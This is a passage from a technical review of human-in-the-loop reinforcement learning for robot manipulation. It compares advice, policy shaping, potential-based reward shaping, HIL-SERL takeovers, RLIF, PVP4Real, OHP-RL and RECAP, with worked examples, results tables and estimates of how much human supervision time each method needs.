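All four methods assume that the teacher watches every step, which is tiring for a person. *Interactive Teaching Strategies for Agent Training* (Amir, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) therefore tested students that ask for help. A student could ask when its own action values were far apart, when they were close together, or when the state was unlike any it had seen. None of these methods worked as well as mistake correcting. After 200 games of training with a teacher, students with mistake correcting averaged 3,056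 points, and those with the next best method averaged 2,688. But the teacher had to look at 72,382 states for mistake correcting, compared with 6,359 for the most demanding student-led method.

Amir and colleagues then combined the two approaches. The student asks for attention when its own values suggest that the state is important, and the teacher decides whether to give advice. The combination matched the rewards from mistake correcting, and the teacher looked at about 11% fewer states (64,711). But the teaching period was longer, at 140 games compared with 50 or 90 (the paper gives both figures). They point out that this matters little for a driver who is in the car anyway, but a lot for an expert who has to come to a laboratory. Even the reduced number of states is far too high for most people, since at one second per state it would take about 18 hours.

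Having the agent ask for help when it was uncertain worked poorly in Pac-Man, because action values are often close together when little is at stake. Amir and colleagues expect this approach to work better in tasks where mistakes are easy to reverse and few states are critical.

### Policy shaping: labels as evidence about the best action

A person who can't name the right action may still recognise a wrong one. In *Policy Shaping* (2013), Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues let a person label each action "right" or "wrong", as in TAMER, but treat the label as evidence about which action is best instead of as a reward. Let C be the probability that a label is correct, and let Δ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" labels for an action in a given state. The probability that the action is best is then

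$$P(\text{best}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

If each of the operator's labels has an 80% chance of being correct (C = 0.8), three "right" labels for an action give a 98.5% probability that it is right. A fourth label of "wrong" lowers this to 94%. Two labels of each kind leave it at 50%. If the operator is barely better than chance, with C at 0.55, three "right" labels and one "wrong" give only 60%.

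This formula applies to each action separately. Griffith and colleagues then assume that only one action is best in each state, so evidence for one action counts against the others. With C at 0.8, each net "right" label multiplies an action's weight by 0.8/0.2, or 4. Suppose lining up the module has a net score of 2, wiggling it has 0 and pressing at once has −1. Their weights are then 16, 1 and 0.25, which give probabilities of about 93%, 6% and 1%.

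The agent also estimates probabilities from its own experience, and the algorithm multiplies the two sets. If experience gives pressing 60% and the other two actions 20% each, the combined probability of lining up the module is 90%. Enough contrary experience can later outweigh the labels, unless the designer has set C too high. At C = 1, one mistaken "wrong" label rules out an action permanently.

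Repeated mistakes are a more likely problem, because the formula treats every label as independent evidence. An operator who wrongly believes that pressing at once is right will probably approve of it every time. With C at 0.7, five such labels would make the algorithm assign a probability of almost 99% to that action being right. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, acknowledge that independence is only an approximation for this reason.

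Griffith and colleagues tested policy shaping on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a program supplying the labels. They scored each method on a scale where 0 is the performance of an agent without feedback and 1 is the maximum possible reward. When every action received a correct label, policy shaping scored 0.77 in Pac-Man and 0.45 in Frogger, while turning the same labels into rewards scored 0.54 and 0.11. When half the actions received a label and 80% of the labels were correct, policy shaping still scored higher in Frogger (0.22 against 0.05). It scored lower in Pac-Man (0.13 against 0.17), but the difference was well within the variation between runs.

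Cederborg and colleagues repeated the test with 26 people, who watched videos of Pac-Man and pressed one key for a correct action and another for a bad one. On one board, agents averaged 354 points without any labels, 372 with a program's labels and 413 with people's. The program's labels followed only one winning strategy and marked other good moves as wrong, whereas people recognised several winning strategies. The researchers collected all the labels before the agents started learning, so the results help show how to interpret human judgements but don't measure the value of giving them live.

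These teachers were silent about 30% of the time. Treating silence as approval improved learning, even when the instructions told people that the agent would take silence as criticism. Cederborg and colleagues are cautious about this result, because the play in the videos was better than random and approving every action would also have helped.

### Reward shaping and the potential function

Reward shaping adds a bonus to the task's own reward after each step, so that the agent receives some guidance before it first succeeds. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a type of bonus that does not change which policy is best. The designer gives each state a *potential*, Φ(s), which estimates how promising it is. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

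$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The agent gains reward when the potential rises and loses it when the potential falls. Over an attempt of T steps, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \left[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\right] + \left[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2)-\gamma\Phi(s_1)\right] + \dots = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent's actions don't affect the starting state, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the policies keep the same ranking. The same reasoning applies from any later state. As *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) explains, each optimal action value falls by Φ(s), which is the same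 for every action in that state.

If the module's potential is 0 far from the slot and 1 close to it, and γ is 0.99, the arm gets a bonus of 0.99 for moving closer and −1 for moving back. With the second bonus discounted by γ, the two add up to zero, so the arm gains nothing by going back and forth.

The final state must have a potential of zero, even if it looks promising. Suppose a jam ends the attempt and the designer gives the jammed module a potential of 0.9 because it is close to the slot. The arm then keeps a bonus of 0.9γ<sup>T</sup> for jamming it. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) states this condition and notes that the guarantee still holds if the potential changes during training. An operator can therefore revise the potential while the arm practises.

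A wrong potential can send the agent exploring in the wrong direction, but it leaves the best policy unchanged. Even a sensible potential may not speed up learning. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that the benefit depends on the agent's initial value estimates and on the task's own rewards. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, a move that raises the potential from 10 to 10.05 earns a bonus of 0.99 × 10.05 − 10, or about −0.05. An agent whose estimates all start at zero will then prefer actions it has never tried to the one that made progress. Subtracting 10 from both potentials makes the bonus positive without changing which state has the higher potential.

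### Why ordinary human bonuses are not safe

An operator who rewards good movements rarely subtracts exactly the right amount when the arm undoes them. In the earlier example, where the operator approved each step towards the slot, the endless loop had a return of about 50. Even with a real reward of 10 for seating the module, finishing has a return of only 14.5, so the loop is still the best policy.

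When Griffith and colleagues converted labels into rewards, the agent in Frogger could get stuck in endless loops if feedback was infrequent or inconsistent. They had to keep the bonus at 1 to prevent this. In Pac-Man, the agent moved back and forth between neighbouring squares until the ghost came near.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the original reward, only potential-based bonuses are guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged in every task. Giving each bonus only once stops the agent from collecting it endlessly, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that such milestone bonuses can still change which route the agent prefers.

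Researchers have looked for ways to use arbitrary bonuses without changing the best policy. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a way to convert any bonus into a potential-based one in 2015, but Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion can still alter the best policy. Behboudian's group instead proposed gradually shrinking the bonuses to zero by the end of training, so that the human advice influences early exploration but the task's reward alone determines the final policy.

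### Subgoals, gaze and language

A subgoal specifies what the agent should achieve next, and the agent learns the necessary movements through practice. For the memory module, the subgoals might be to hold it above the slot, fit its edges into the openings and press it down. Subgoals can be built into the potential used for reward shaping. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that the potential can depend on every state visited so far, so it can rise as the agent reaches each subgoal in order. With this kind of shaping, a badly chosen subgoal slows learning but does not change the best policy.

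Another way is to have an upper policy choose subgoals and lower policies carry them out. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) describes a system by Le and colleagues in which a person corrects the choice of subgoal. The upper policy learns from these corrections with DAgger, and the lower policies learn to reach the subgoals by reinforcement learning. In Montezuma's Revenge, this system needed substantially less data than conventional imitation learning. But because the upper policy imitates the person, rewards can improve how the agent reaches each subgoal without correcting a poor choice of subgoals.

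An attention map made from a person's gaze marks the important parts of each image, and the agent learns to give those parts more weight. Such a map might have helped Pomerleau's network, which steered by the ditch instead of the road. A map can also mislead the agent. If an operator watches the gripper and ignores the slot, the arm may learn to neglect the part of the image that shows whether the module is straight. Better rewards will not help much in that case, because the policy lacks the information it needs to earn them.

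Spoken or written hints can serve as any of these inputs, depending on how the system translates them. *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018) treats verbal instructions to a reinforcement learning agent as advice about actions. *CueLearner* cites a system by Shi and colleagues that uses instructions such as "tilt your hand more to the left" to adjust a cloned policy after training, although the policy needs special training to respond to them. Language also adds a possible source of error, because the system can misinterpret a correct instruction, for example by taking "left" to mean the robot's left when the operator meant their own.

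### Relative corrections

A directional correction such as "further left" gives the agent more information than "wrong", and the person doesn't need to know the exact action. *CueLearner* trains a feedback model on such corrections to predict which way and how far an action should move. The model adjusts the agent's proposed action repeatedly until further changes are negligible. Early in training, it guides every second episode, and the resulting experience goes into the replay buffer.

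In a simulated billiards game, 500 to 1,000 corrections reduced the training needed by about a third. Approving or disapproving of single actions took five times as many labels for the same speed-up. When a four-legged robot had to walk to a goal, 350 to 500 corrections were enough. That task took nearly ten times as many approvals, but only 50 to 100 demonstrated actions. The demonstrations probably did so well because walking straight towards the goal was already a good strategy.

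Programs supplied the labels in these comparisons. In a separate test, the researchers gave 500 corrections themselves in under 40 minutes, and the resulting policy guided a real robot through obstacle courses. They gave these corrections before reinforcement learning began, but the feedback model continued to apply them during training.

Mistakes in the feedback model matter less when it guides exploration, because the agent still learns from the task's reward. The same kind of model can also adjust a finished policy, but then no reward corrects its mistakes. In one test, researchers moved a trained policy to a very different simulated environment, where it reached the goal 68% of the time and collided 4% of the time. When the feedback model could change the agent's direction without limit, success fell to 61% and collisions rose to 21%. A planning program with the same freedom reached the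 goal 93% of the time, so the feedback model did worse because it had not learned the large corrections the new environment required.

No experiment compares all these forms of input, so the table compares them only roughly, by what each requires from a person.

| Form | Effort | Skill required | Information conveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action advice | One answer per advised state, plus any time spent watching | Knowing the right action | What to do in one state |
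| Right/wrong labels | One key press per labelled action | Recognising a good action | Whether an action was right, but not what to do instead |
| Potential function | Mostly design work before training, with optional revisions | Expressing progress as a number | How promising each state is |
| Subgoals | A few choices per attempt | Knowing the stages of the task | What to achieve next, but not how |
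| Gaze | Little beyond watching or doing the task, but needs a way to record gaze | Knowing what to look at | Which parts of an image matter |
| Language | A short instruction | Describing the action or goal clearly | Anything from one direction to a whole plan, if the system understands it |
| Relative corrections | About five seconds per label in *CueLearner* | Seeing which way to adjust an action | The direction of improvement, but not its size |

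## Human takeovers during reinforcement learning

In a takeover, the person moves the arm, whereas with advice and relative corrections the agent still moves it. The training data from a takeover therefore include steps that the policy did not choose. HG-DAgger trains the policy to imitate those steps. A reinforcement learning algorithm can instead treat them as experience generated by someone else, and it can also learn from the intervention itself.

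### What HIL-SERL does with a takeover

HIL-SERL is the system with which Luo and colleagues trained their arm to seat the memory module. It works like this:

1. The operator collects examples for the success classifier that supplies the reward, which takes about five minutes. For the memory module, the classifier's accuracy was 97%.
2. The 20 to 30 initial demonstrations go into a demonstration buffer.
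3. The arm starts practising, at ten actions per second. Its own steps go into a separate RL buffer.
4. When the arm gets stuck or is heading for a state it can't recover from, the operator takes over with a 3D mouse and later returns control. The steps from the takeover go into both buffers.
5. Meanwhile, another process keeps updating the action values and the policy, and regularly sends the new policy to the arm. Half of every training batch comes from each buffer.

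The equal split gives human data a lot of weight. If the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 steps and the RL buffer holds 30,000, each demonstration step is sampled 15 times as often as each RL step. A few minutes of human control therefore continue to influence training long after the operator stops intervening.

The updates use an off-policy algorithm called RLPD. For each recorded step, it reduces the squared error

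$$\left(Q(s,a)-\left[r+\gamma\,Q'(s',a')\right]\right)^2$$

where s′ is the next state, a′ is an action that the current policy would choose there, and Q′ is a slowly changing copy of the action values that keeps the target steady. The policy then shifts towards actions with high values, with a bonus for staying random enough to explore.

Suppose the operator backs a jammed module out of the slot. This step earns no reward, but it leads to a state with a value of 0.6, from which the arm often succeeds. With the discount factor of 0.97 that Luo and colleagues used for this task, the target for backing out is 0.58. If the arm later learns a quick twist with a value of 0.7, it will start using the twist, whereas HG-DAgger would count the twist as an error because it differs from what the operator did.

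Operators take over often at the start and less as the policy improves. Luo and colleagues found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let the arm explore. Training on the memory module took an hour and a half, including resets and pauses. The arm took about 32,000 steps in that time, a little under an hour of movement.

### Why long rescues inflate the value estimates

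Luo and colleagues warn operators against persistently giving long takeovers that end in success. They say this makes the value estimates too high, particularly early in training, and can make training unstable, but they don't explain the mechanism. They describe their own early takeovers as long and sparse, so the warning seems to be about frequent long takeovers.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, trace the problem to the policy's bad actions just before a takeover. The policy may act well for a while, then badly, until the operator steps in and the attempt succeeds. The only reward comes at the end, and the updates pass it back through the whole attempt, so the bad actions get credit for a success that happened in spite of them.

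For example, suppose the arm tilts the module, and the operator takes over and seats it 30 steps later. With a discount factor of 0.97, the arm's last action before the takeover appears to have led to a return of about 0.40. If the arm on its own would recover from such a tilt only once in 20 attempts, in the same number of steps, the action's real value is about 0.02.

In principle, the update should avoid this mistake because it values the next state by what the policy would do there, not what the operator did. But the arm never carried out the policy's action at the moment of the takeover. The algorithm must estimate that action's value from similar actions, and the only action recorded in that state is the operator's, which worked. This may explain why the length of an intervention matters, although neither group tested this. During a long rescue, the arm passes through many states in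 which the data contain only the operator's successful actions. After a short correction, the policy acts again from the corrected state, and its failures there lower the estimates.

Liu and colleagues compared HIL-SERL's value estimates with the returns that followed. During the poor behavior before takeovers, the estimates were too high in all five tasks, by 0.02 to 0.11 on average. The true overestimate is probably larger, because the operator's rescue raised those returns.

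Their remedy, PACT, first uses a model trained on the demonstrations to find where progress went backwards before a takeover. It then checks whether the policy's action has a higher estimated value than the operator's at the moment of takeover. If so, it subtracts the difference from the targets for the stretch where progress went backwards, with the largest reductions at the end. PACT overcorrected. Its estimates were too low in every task and further from the measured returns than HIL-SERL's in four out of five. Underestimates do less damage than overestimates, however, because the policy favours actions with high estimated values and so tends to choose those whose values are overestimated.

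### Reinforcement learning and imitation from similar corrections

Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with imitation learning on 12 tasks, with 100 test attempts for each policy. HIL-SERL succeeded on every attempt, while the imitation baselines had an average success rate of 49.7%.

| Task | Imitation: success | Imitation: seconds per attempt | HIL-SERL: seconds per attempt | HIL-SERL: training hours |
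|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory module | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Clipping a cable in place | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 | 1.25 |
| Car dashboard panel, two arms | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 | 2 |
| Handing over an object, two arms | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 | 2.5 |
| Timing belt on pulleys, two arms | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 | 6 |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 8% | – | – | 1.25 |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 | 1 |
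| Average of all tasks | 49.7% | 9.6 | 5.4 | – |

Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours on every task except the timing belt. Three policies chained together assembled a whole IKEA shelf in ten out of ten attempts, compared with one out of ten for imitation learning.

For ten of the 12 tasks, the baseline was HG-DAgger. It started with a policy cloned from the same number of demonstrations as HIL-SERL had and ran for the same number of attempts, and the operators aimed for a similar number of takeovers per attempt. For Jenga and object flipping, where takeovers are difficult, the baseline was plain behavioural cloning on 50 and 200 demonstrations respectively. Without those two tasks, the baseline average rises to 54.2%, so they do not account for the gap.

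The match in human data is approximate, because the operators could not set the length of each takeover in advance. But they had to keep correcting the HG-DAgger policies frequently, while they corrected the HIL-SERL policies less and less, so a shortage of human data is unlikely to explain the imitation learner's worse results. HIL-SERL also had the success classifier, which HG-DAgger cannot use. That advantage is part of what the experiment tests, since the two methods differ in whether they learn from a reward. A run of 100 successes is consistent with a true success rate as low as about 97%.

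HIL-SERL is faster than imitation learning because it discounts later rewards, which imitation learning does not do. At ten actions per second, HIL-SERL inserted the memory module in about 48 actions, while the imitation learner took about 83. With a discount factor of 0.97, the faster insertion has nearly three times the return.

To find out why HIL-SERL was so reliable, Luo and colleagues mapped where the gripper went during training. The paths gradually formed a funnel, wide at the starting positions and narrow at the slot, while HG-DAgger's paths stayed more spread out. They also made small random changes to the policy's actions and recalculated the values. Inside the funnel, these changes affected the values strongly, so the algorithm had learned which movements the insertion depended on. A policy that practises learns which of its own errors lead to failure, while an imitation learner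 gets information about an error only if the operator reacts to it.

The trained policies could also recover from interference. When researchers moved the motherboard during an insertion, the arm followed it, and when they forced a gripper open, the arm grasped the object again. These demonstrations had no success counts, so they show that recovery is possible but not how often it works.

### What live correction adds

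Luo and colleagues also trained a version of HIL-SERL without takeovers. To compensate, they gave it 200 demonstrations, about ten times the usual number. Together with the imitation baselines, this makes it possible to separate the effect of takeovers from that of reinforcement learning:

| Task | Cloning, 200 demonstrations | HG-DAgger | Reinforcement learning, 200 demonstrations, no takeovers | HIL-SERL |
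|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory module | 12% | 29% | 48% | 100% |
| Dashboard panel | 35% | 41% | 0% | 100% |
| Object flipping | 46% | – | 100% | 100% |

For the memory module, takeovers and reinforcement learning each helped, but neither was enough alone. For the dashboard panel, by contrast, reinforcement learning never succeeded without takeovers, and even plain cloning did better. Two arms have to grasp the panel, lift it and line up several pins, and only a complete assembly earns a reward. A person who steps in can bring the arms from a failed grasp to a finished assembly, which gives the algorithm rewarded experience that starts from the arms' own mistakes.

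This is the closest that the HIL-SERL experiments come to isolating the effect of when human input arrives. As with early and late comparisons of clips, the content of the input changes along with its timing, because takeovers start from states that the learner reached and demonstrations do not. The amount of human control may also differ. The result shows that ten times as many ordinary demonstrations can't replace corrections, but it doesn't rule out that recordings of recoveries made before training could.

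Object flipping is the exception. The arm swings a pan to turn over the object inside, which takes about four seconds, and much of the movement has to run without adjustment. Practice that started from the demonstrations was enough to perfect it. More demonstrations did not help cloning, which succeeded 47% of the time with 20 and 46% with 200. Two other reinforcement learning methods that started from demonstrations reached 95% and 97%. Luo and colleagues call takeovers "challenging and undesirable" in this task, so HIL-SERL probably had few of them to learn from, and the comparison is weak evidence about their value.

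The Jenga task had no takeovers. The arm swings a whip to knock one block out of the tower, too fast for anyone to correct the movement halfway. Luo and colleagues therefore gave the algorithm 30 demonstrations and trained it for an hour and a quarter, after which it succeeded in all 100 test attempts. If HIL-RL requires human input during training, this run should be grouped with SERL instead.

The learned policies also differed. In the Jenga task, the policy made almost the same movement every time. In the memory module task, its actions varied a lot at first and became precise only near the slot, where it had to react to what the cameras showed. Live corrections seem most useful for tasks like the second, where an attempt can go wrong gradually and a person has time to notice.

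### HIL-SERL in other laboratories

Other groups have since used HIL-SERL as a baseline, with much less consistent results. Liu and colleagues measured an average success rate of 58% over five tasks, compared with 82.5% for PACT. HIL-SERL reached 85% at pressing down a toaster handle but only 10% at moving a component from one peg to another, after more than two hours of training.

In *Res-HIL*, Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues (2026) repeated each training run three times. With 20 demonstrations, HIL-SERL succeeded 100% and 94% of the time on two versions of putting a peg in a hole. It failed completely at routing a cable around an obstacle and plugging it in, whether the policy had two cameras or three. Training stopped after only 45 minutes, whereas Luo and colleagues needed two hours for the dashboard panel. Still, a policy trained only by cloning the same 20 demonstrations succeeded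 at the cable task 46% of the time with two cameras and 70% with three.

Another task in *Res-HIL* shows a drawback of optimising a reward. The arm had to fit a lid into an opening, one edge first, to avoid damaging the parts. HIL-SERL got the lid in every time, but in 16% of attempts it pushed the lid straight through. Its successful attempts took about two seconds, compared with six or more for the policies that stayed close to the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning is free to depart from the demonstrations, so it can improve on a slow operator but can also skip steps that the operator took for a good reason.

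Huang, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *HiFun*, tested HIL-SERL on multi-fingered robot hands. The tasks included using a power drill and levering a tool out of foam through a narrow opening. When the operator controlled the hand with a glove, average success was 4.5%. In four of the six tasks, the operators could not give reliable corrections, so the researchers counted success as zero.

HiFun makes the hand easier to correct. The robot first learns a finger movement for the task, starting from a demonstration in which a person guides its fingers by hand, and the researchers then freeze that movement. During the main training, the operator steers the arm and triggers the finger movement with a button. When HIL-SERL's operators used the same button, its average success rate rose only to 13.7%, because its policy still had to learn to control every finger joint. The policy often brought the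 arm to the right place and then failed to complete the contact. HiFun's policy decides only how to move the arm and when to trigger the fingers, and it averaged 98.3% within an hour of training.

The researchers who made these comparisons all had a stake in the results, since Luo and colleagues chose the tasks for their own system and the later groups were each promoting a replacement for it. The results suggest that HIL-SERL does well at fairly short tasks that a person can easily correct, such as insertions. It did not keep its perfect record on long sequences or with robot hands that a person can barely control. Luo and colleagues were unsure whether the method would work for much longer tasks.

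### Penalising the takeover

In HIL-SERL, a takeover counts as ordinary experience, and its timing has no effect on the reward. But an operator usually steps in because something has gone wrong. *RLIF*, which Luo, Levine and others published in 2023, turns this into the reward itself:

$$r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the person takes over right after action } a_t \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

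An off-policy algorithm then updates the action values in the usual way:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow r_t + \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})$$

If the operator always takes over shortly after the module tilts, the last action before the takeover has a value of −1. With a discount factor of 0.97, an action ten steps earlier that made the takeover inevitable has a value of about −0.74, ignoring anything that happens afterwards. Lining the module up properly avoids a takeover and has a value of 0, so the arm learns to do that.

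This rule needs no success classifier, and the operator only has to recognise trouble, not correct it well. Luo and colleagues cite theoretical results from this work to explain why reinforcement learning can outperform DAgger, and they note that the gap tends to grow as the corrections get worse. Its weakness is that it relies entirely on when the operator steps in. An arm that hovers harmlessly above the slot earns the same perfect score of zero as one that seats the module, unless the operator also takes over when nothing is happening.

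Res-HIL avoids this by adding a small penalty to a task reward instead of replacing it. The task reward is 10 for success and −2 for failure. The last action before a takeover is penalized by 0.05, the one before it by 0.03, and the one before that by 0.018. Only the first two takeovers in an attempt count, so that the penalties can't outweigh the reward for finishing. In the easier peg task, the full method reached a 100% success rate in eight minutes. Without the penalties, it was at 92% after 30 minutes and still needed regular help.

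### Assigning a value to each action

A takeover also provides two actions for the same state, the one the policy proposed and the one the operator chose instead. Proxy value propagation (PVP) gives them opposite values. Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) adapted PVP, their earlier method, to real robots in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* and called the result PVP4Real.

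If a<sub>h</sub> is the operator's action and a<sub>n</sub> is the policy's rejected one, the algorithm reduces this error for every step of a takeover:

$$\left|Q(s,a_h)-B\right|^2+\left|Q(s,a_n)+B\right|^2$$

B is a positive constant, which Peng and colleagues set to 1. The operator's action therefore moves towards a value of 1 and the rejected action towards −1. A further error term spreads these values to the rest of the data, including the steps that the robot took on its own:

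$$\left|Q(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right|^2$$

This is the usual update without the reward. An unassisted action gets a high value if it leads to a state where a good action is available. The policy learns to choose high-valued actions, and PVP4Real also trains it to imitate the operator directly.

Suppose the arm has tilted the module and would next press down, but the operator backs it out. PVP4Real moves the value of pressing towards −1 and the value of backing out towards 1. Once the arm has learned to back out, the tilted state has a high value, so with a discount factor of 0.99, the action that caused the tilt has a target value of 0.99. RLIF would give that action a reward of −1 for prompting the takeover. PVP4Real is therefore better suited to teaching a robot to recover from bad states than to avoid them, unless the operator intervenes before the robot reaches one.

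Peng and colleagues trained a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot to move forward without hitting anything and to follow a person. Each run took at most 15 minutes, with no reward and no earlier training. In the collision-avoidance task, the policy learned from raw camera and depth images. These tasks suit the method because a person can steer the robot easily, while a reward for following someone at a comfortable distance would be awkward to write.

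PVP4Real was tested more systematically in a driving simulator, where a trained program acted as the operator and took over whenever the learner chose an action that the program would rarely choose. Within 40,000 steps, ordinary reinforcement learning had learned almost nothing, while the methods that used takeovers had made clear progress. PVP4Real needed less help from the program than the original PVP did.

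### Treating a takeover as a preference

Another way to use the two actions is as a comparison, like the pairs of clips in preference learning, except that the operator provides it without answering a question. Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, keep a success reward and update the action values as HIL-SERL does. They then add a term to the policy's loss that draws its action ã towards the operator's and pushes it away from the rejected one:

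$$\beta(s)\left(\lVert\tilde a-a_h\rVert-\lVert\tilde a-a_n\rVert\right)$$

The weight β(s) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the state. In states without takeovers, training pushes it towards 0. In states with takeovers, its target is

$$\sigma\left(Q(s,a_h)-Q(s,\tilde a)\right)$$

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The better the operator's action looks in comparison with the policy's current one, the more the preference counts. If the policy has found something better than the correction, the weight falls.

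The learned weight may not fall far. With a single reward of 1 for success, most action values lie roughly between 0 and 1, so the difference between two of them lies between −1 and 1, and the target for the weight only between 0.27 and 0.73. Mo and colleagues report that the learned weight averaged close to 0.5, but its variation between states still mattered. In a task where the arm had to press a bell from above, the learned weight gave 100% success, while a constant weight of 0.5 gave 76%. The learned weight was highest close to the bell, where an approach from the side would knock the bell over.

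On three tasks with a real arm, the methods reached these success rates:

| Method | Use of the takeover | Press a bell | Push a ball | Move a sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | Copy the operator's action | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | Experience for reinforcement learning | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| Modified PVP | Values for both actions | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| SILRI | Reinforcement learning held close to an imitation policy | 100% | 46% | 66% |
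| OHP-RL | Preference between the actions | 100% | 70% | 68% |

The modified PVP used smaller values than the original, and only for the first step of each takeover, to fit a task with a success reward. HACO, an earlier method that also learns from takeovers but ignores the task reward, never exceeded 6%. PVP4Real, by contrast, succeeded on mobile robots. When a robot is following a person, the operator takes over whenever it drifts, so the operator's reactions give a fairly complete description of the task. In the sandbag task, those reactions may give little information about whether the sandbag ended up in the right place.

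OHP-RL and SILRI performed almost equally on the sandbag task, at 68% and 66%, when the operator guided the arm back towards the goal during takeovers. Mo and colleagues then had the operator only move the arm away from danger, and OHP-RL fell to 52% and SILRI to 30%. Rough corrections harm preference learning less than imitation learning, because a preference only requires the operator's action to be better than the one it replaced.

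### Combining imitation with reinforcement learning

HIL-SERL learns from human takeovers without imitating them, but most of its successors reintroduce some imitation. A method can do both, because the same takeover can provide experience for learning action values and an example for the policy to imitate.

Res-HIL keeps a cloned policy fixed and learns a correction to add to its actions. The training loss pulls this correction towards the difference between what the operator did and what the cloned policy would have done. In the easier peg task, success was 100% with this imitation term and 20% without it. Iavorskaia and colleagues also tested a basic version that received takeovers but had no imitation term, no penalties and no rule that the correction starts at zero. Its success rate was at most 24% on any task, compared with 88% to 100% for the full method. A person stepped in during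 training in both versions, so most of the benefit depended on how the algorithm used the takeovers.

Huang and colleagues found that copying all corrections equally was less effective than weighting each one by how much better it was estimated to be than the policy's own action. In two tasks, HiFun succeeded 40% of the time without an imitation term, 60% with equal copying, and 100% with weighting. Like OHP-RL, the weighted version relies on value estimates to judge the operator, so inflated estimates could lead the algorithm to ignore good corrections.

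Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, combined demonstrations, corrections and reinforcement learning on a larger scale in π*0.6 (2025), a vision-language-action model. Such a model is a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It is first trained on demonstrations of many tasks. The robot then practises a particular task, sometimes alone and sometimes with a person who takes over when it makes a mistake.

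A value function, trained on the outcomes, predicts how close the robot is to finishing. The training method, called RECAP, uses these predictions to label each action as better or worse than expected. The policy learns from all the data by supervised learning, with the label as an extra input, and always receives the "better" label when the robot is in use. It can therefore learn from failed attempts without repeating them. The company reported that RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on some of its hardest tasks. The tasks included making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes.

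RECAP gives every human correction the "better" label, whatever the value function predicts. This prevents a poor value estimate from mislabeling good corrections, but it also trains the model to repeat the operator's mistakes.

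## What supervision costs and how human error enters

RECAP treats every human correction as an improvement, but whether that is sensible depends on how well people correct robots. Corrections also take human time, including the time someone spends standing by to give them.

### The labour each method needs

The examples below come from different tasks, so they show what kind of work each method requires, not which method is cheapest.

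| Method | Published example | The person's job while the agent trains | Skill required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 20 to 200 demonstrations per robot task (Luo and colleagues) | None | Doing the task through a control device |
| IRL | One two-minute drive per driving style (Abbeel and Ng) | None in a simulator; resets on a real robot | Doing the task |
| HG-DAgger | 10,000 labels, then up to 2,000 in each of five rounds (Kelly and colleagues) | Watching every attempt and taking over | Getting out of trouble as well as doing the task |
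| Approval | Under two minutes per behaviour (MacGlashan and colleagues) | Watching and reacting at once | Judging an action |
| Comparisons | 30 minutes to 5 hours of answers per task (Christiano and colleagues) | Answering questions from time to time | Judging an outcome |
| Takeovers with reinforcement learning | 20 to 30 demonstrations, then 1 to 6 hours of training (Luo and colleagues) | Watching every attempt and taking over | Getting out of trouble as well as doing the task |

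Resets also take the supervisor's time, which is easy to overlook. In the real-robot experiments in *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), the supervisor repositioned the objects and the arm by hand before every attempt. Any method in which a physical robot practises, including IRL, requires this work.

Robots with more joints need more elaborate equipment for human supervision. A 3D mouse is enough for a simple arm. Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, used a foot pedal and a control device whose joints mirror the robot's. For a humanoid robot, *ROVE* (2026) describes a supervisor who watches for failures and an operator who wears a virtual-reality headset and steers the robot's body and hands through motion capture.

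### A budget for the memory module

Luo and colleagues' figures for the memory module allow a rough estimate of supervision time. The arm moved for about 53 of the 90 minutes of training, and resets and pauses took up the other 37. The share of movement under human control comes from another laboratory. *UniIntervene* (2026) reports that people controlled 32.3% of the steps while training an arm to insert a memory module with HIL-SERL, and 12.1% with the paper's own system, which makes many of the corrections automatically. The estimate also assumes that a demonstration takes 8.3 seconds, the time the imitation policy needed per attempt.

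| Minutes of human time | Cloning, 200 demonstrations | HIL-SERL | HIL-SERL with UniIntervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting examples of success and failure | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Steering demonstrations | 28 | 3 | 3 |
| Steering during takeovers | 0 | 17 | 6 |
| Watching the arm | 0 | 36 | 47 |
| Resets and pauses during training | 0 | 37 | 37 |
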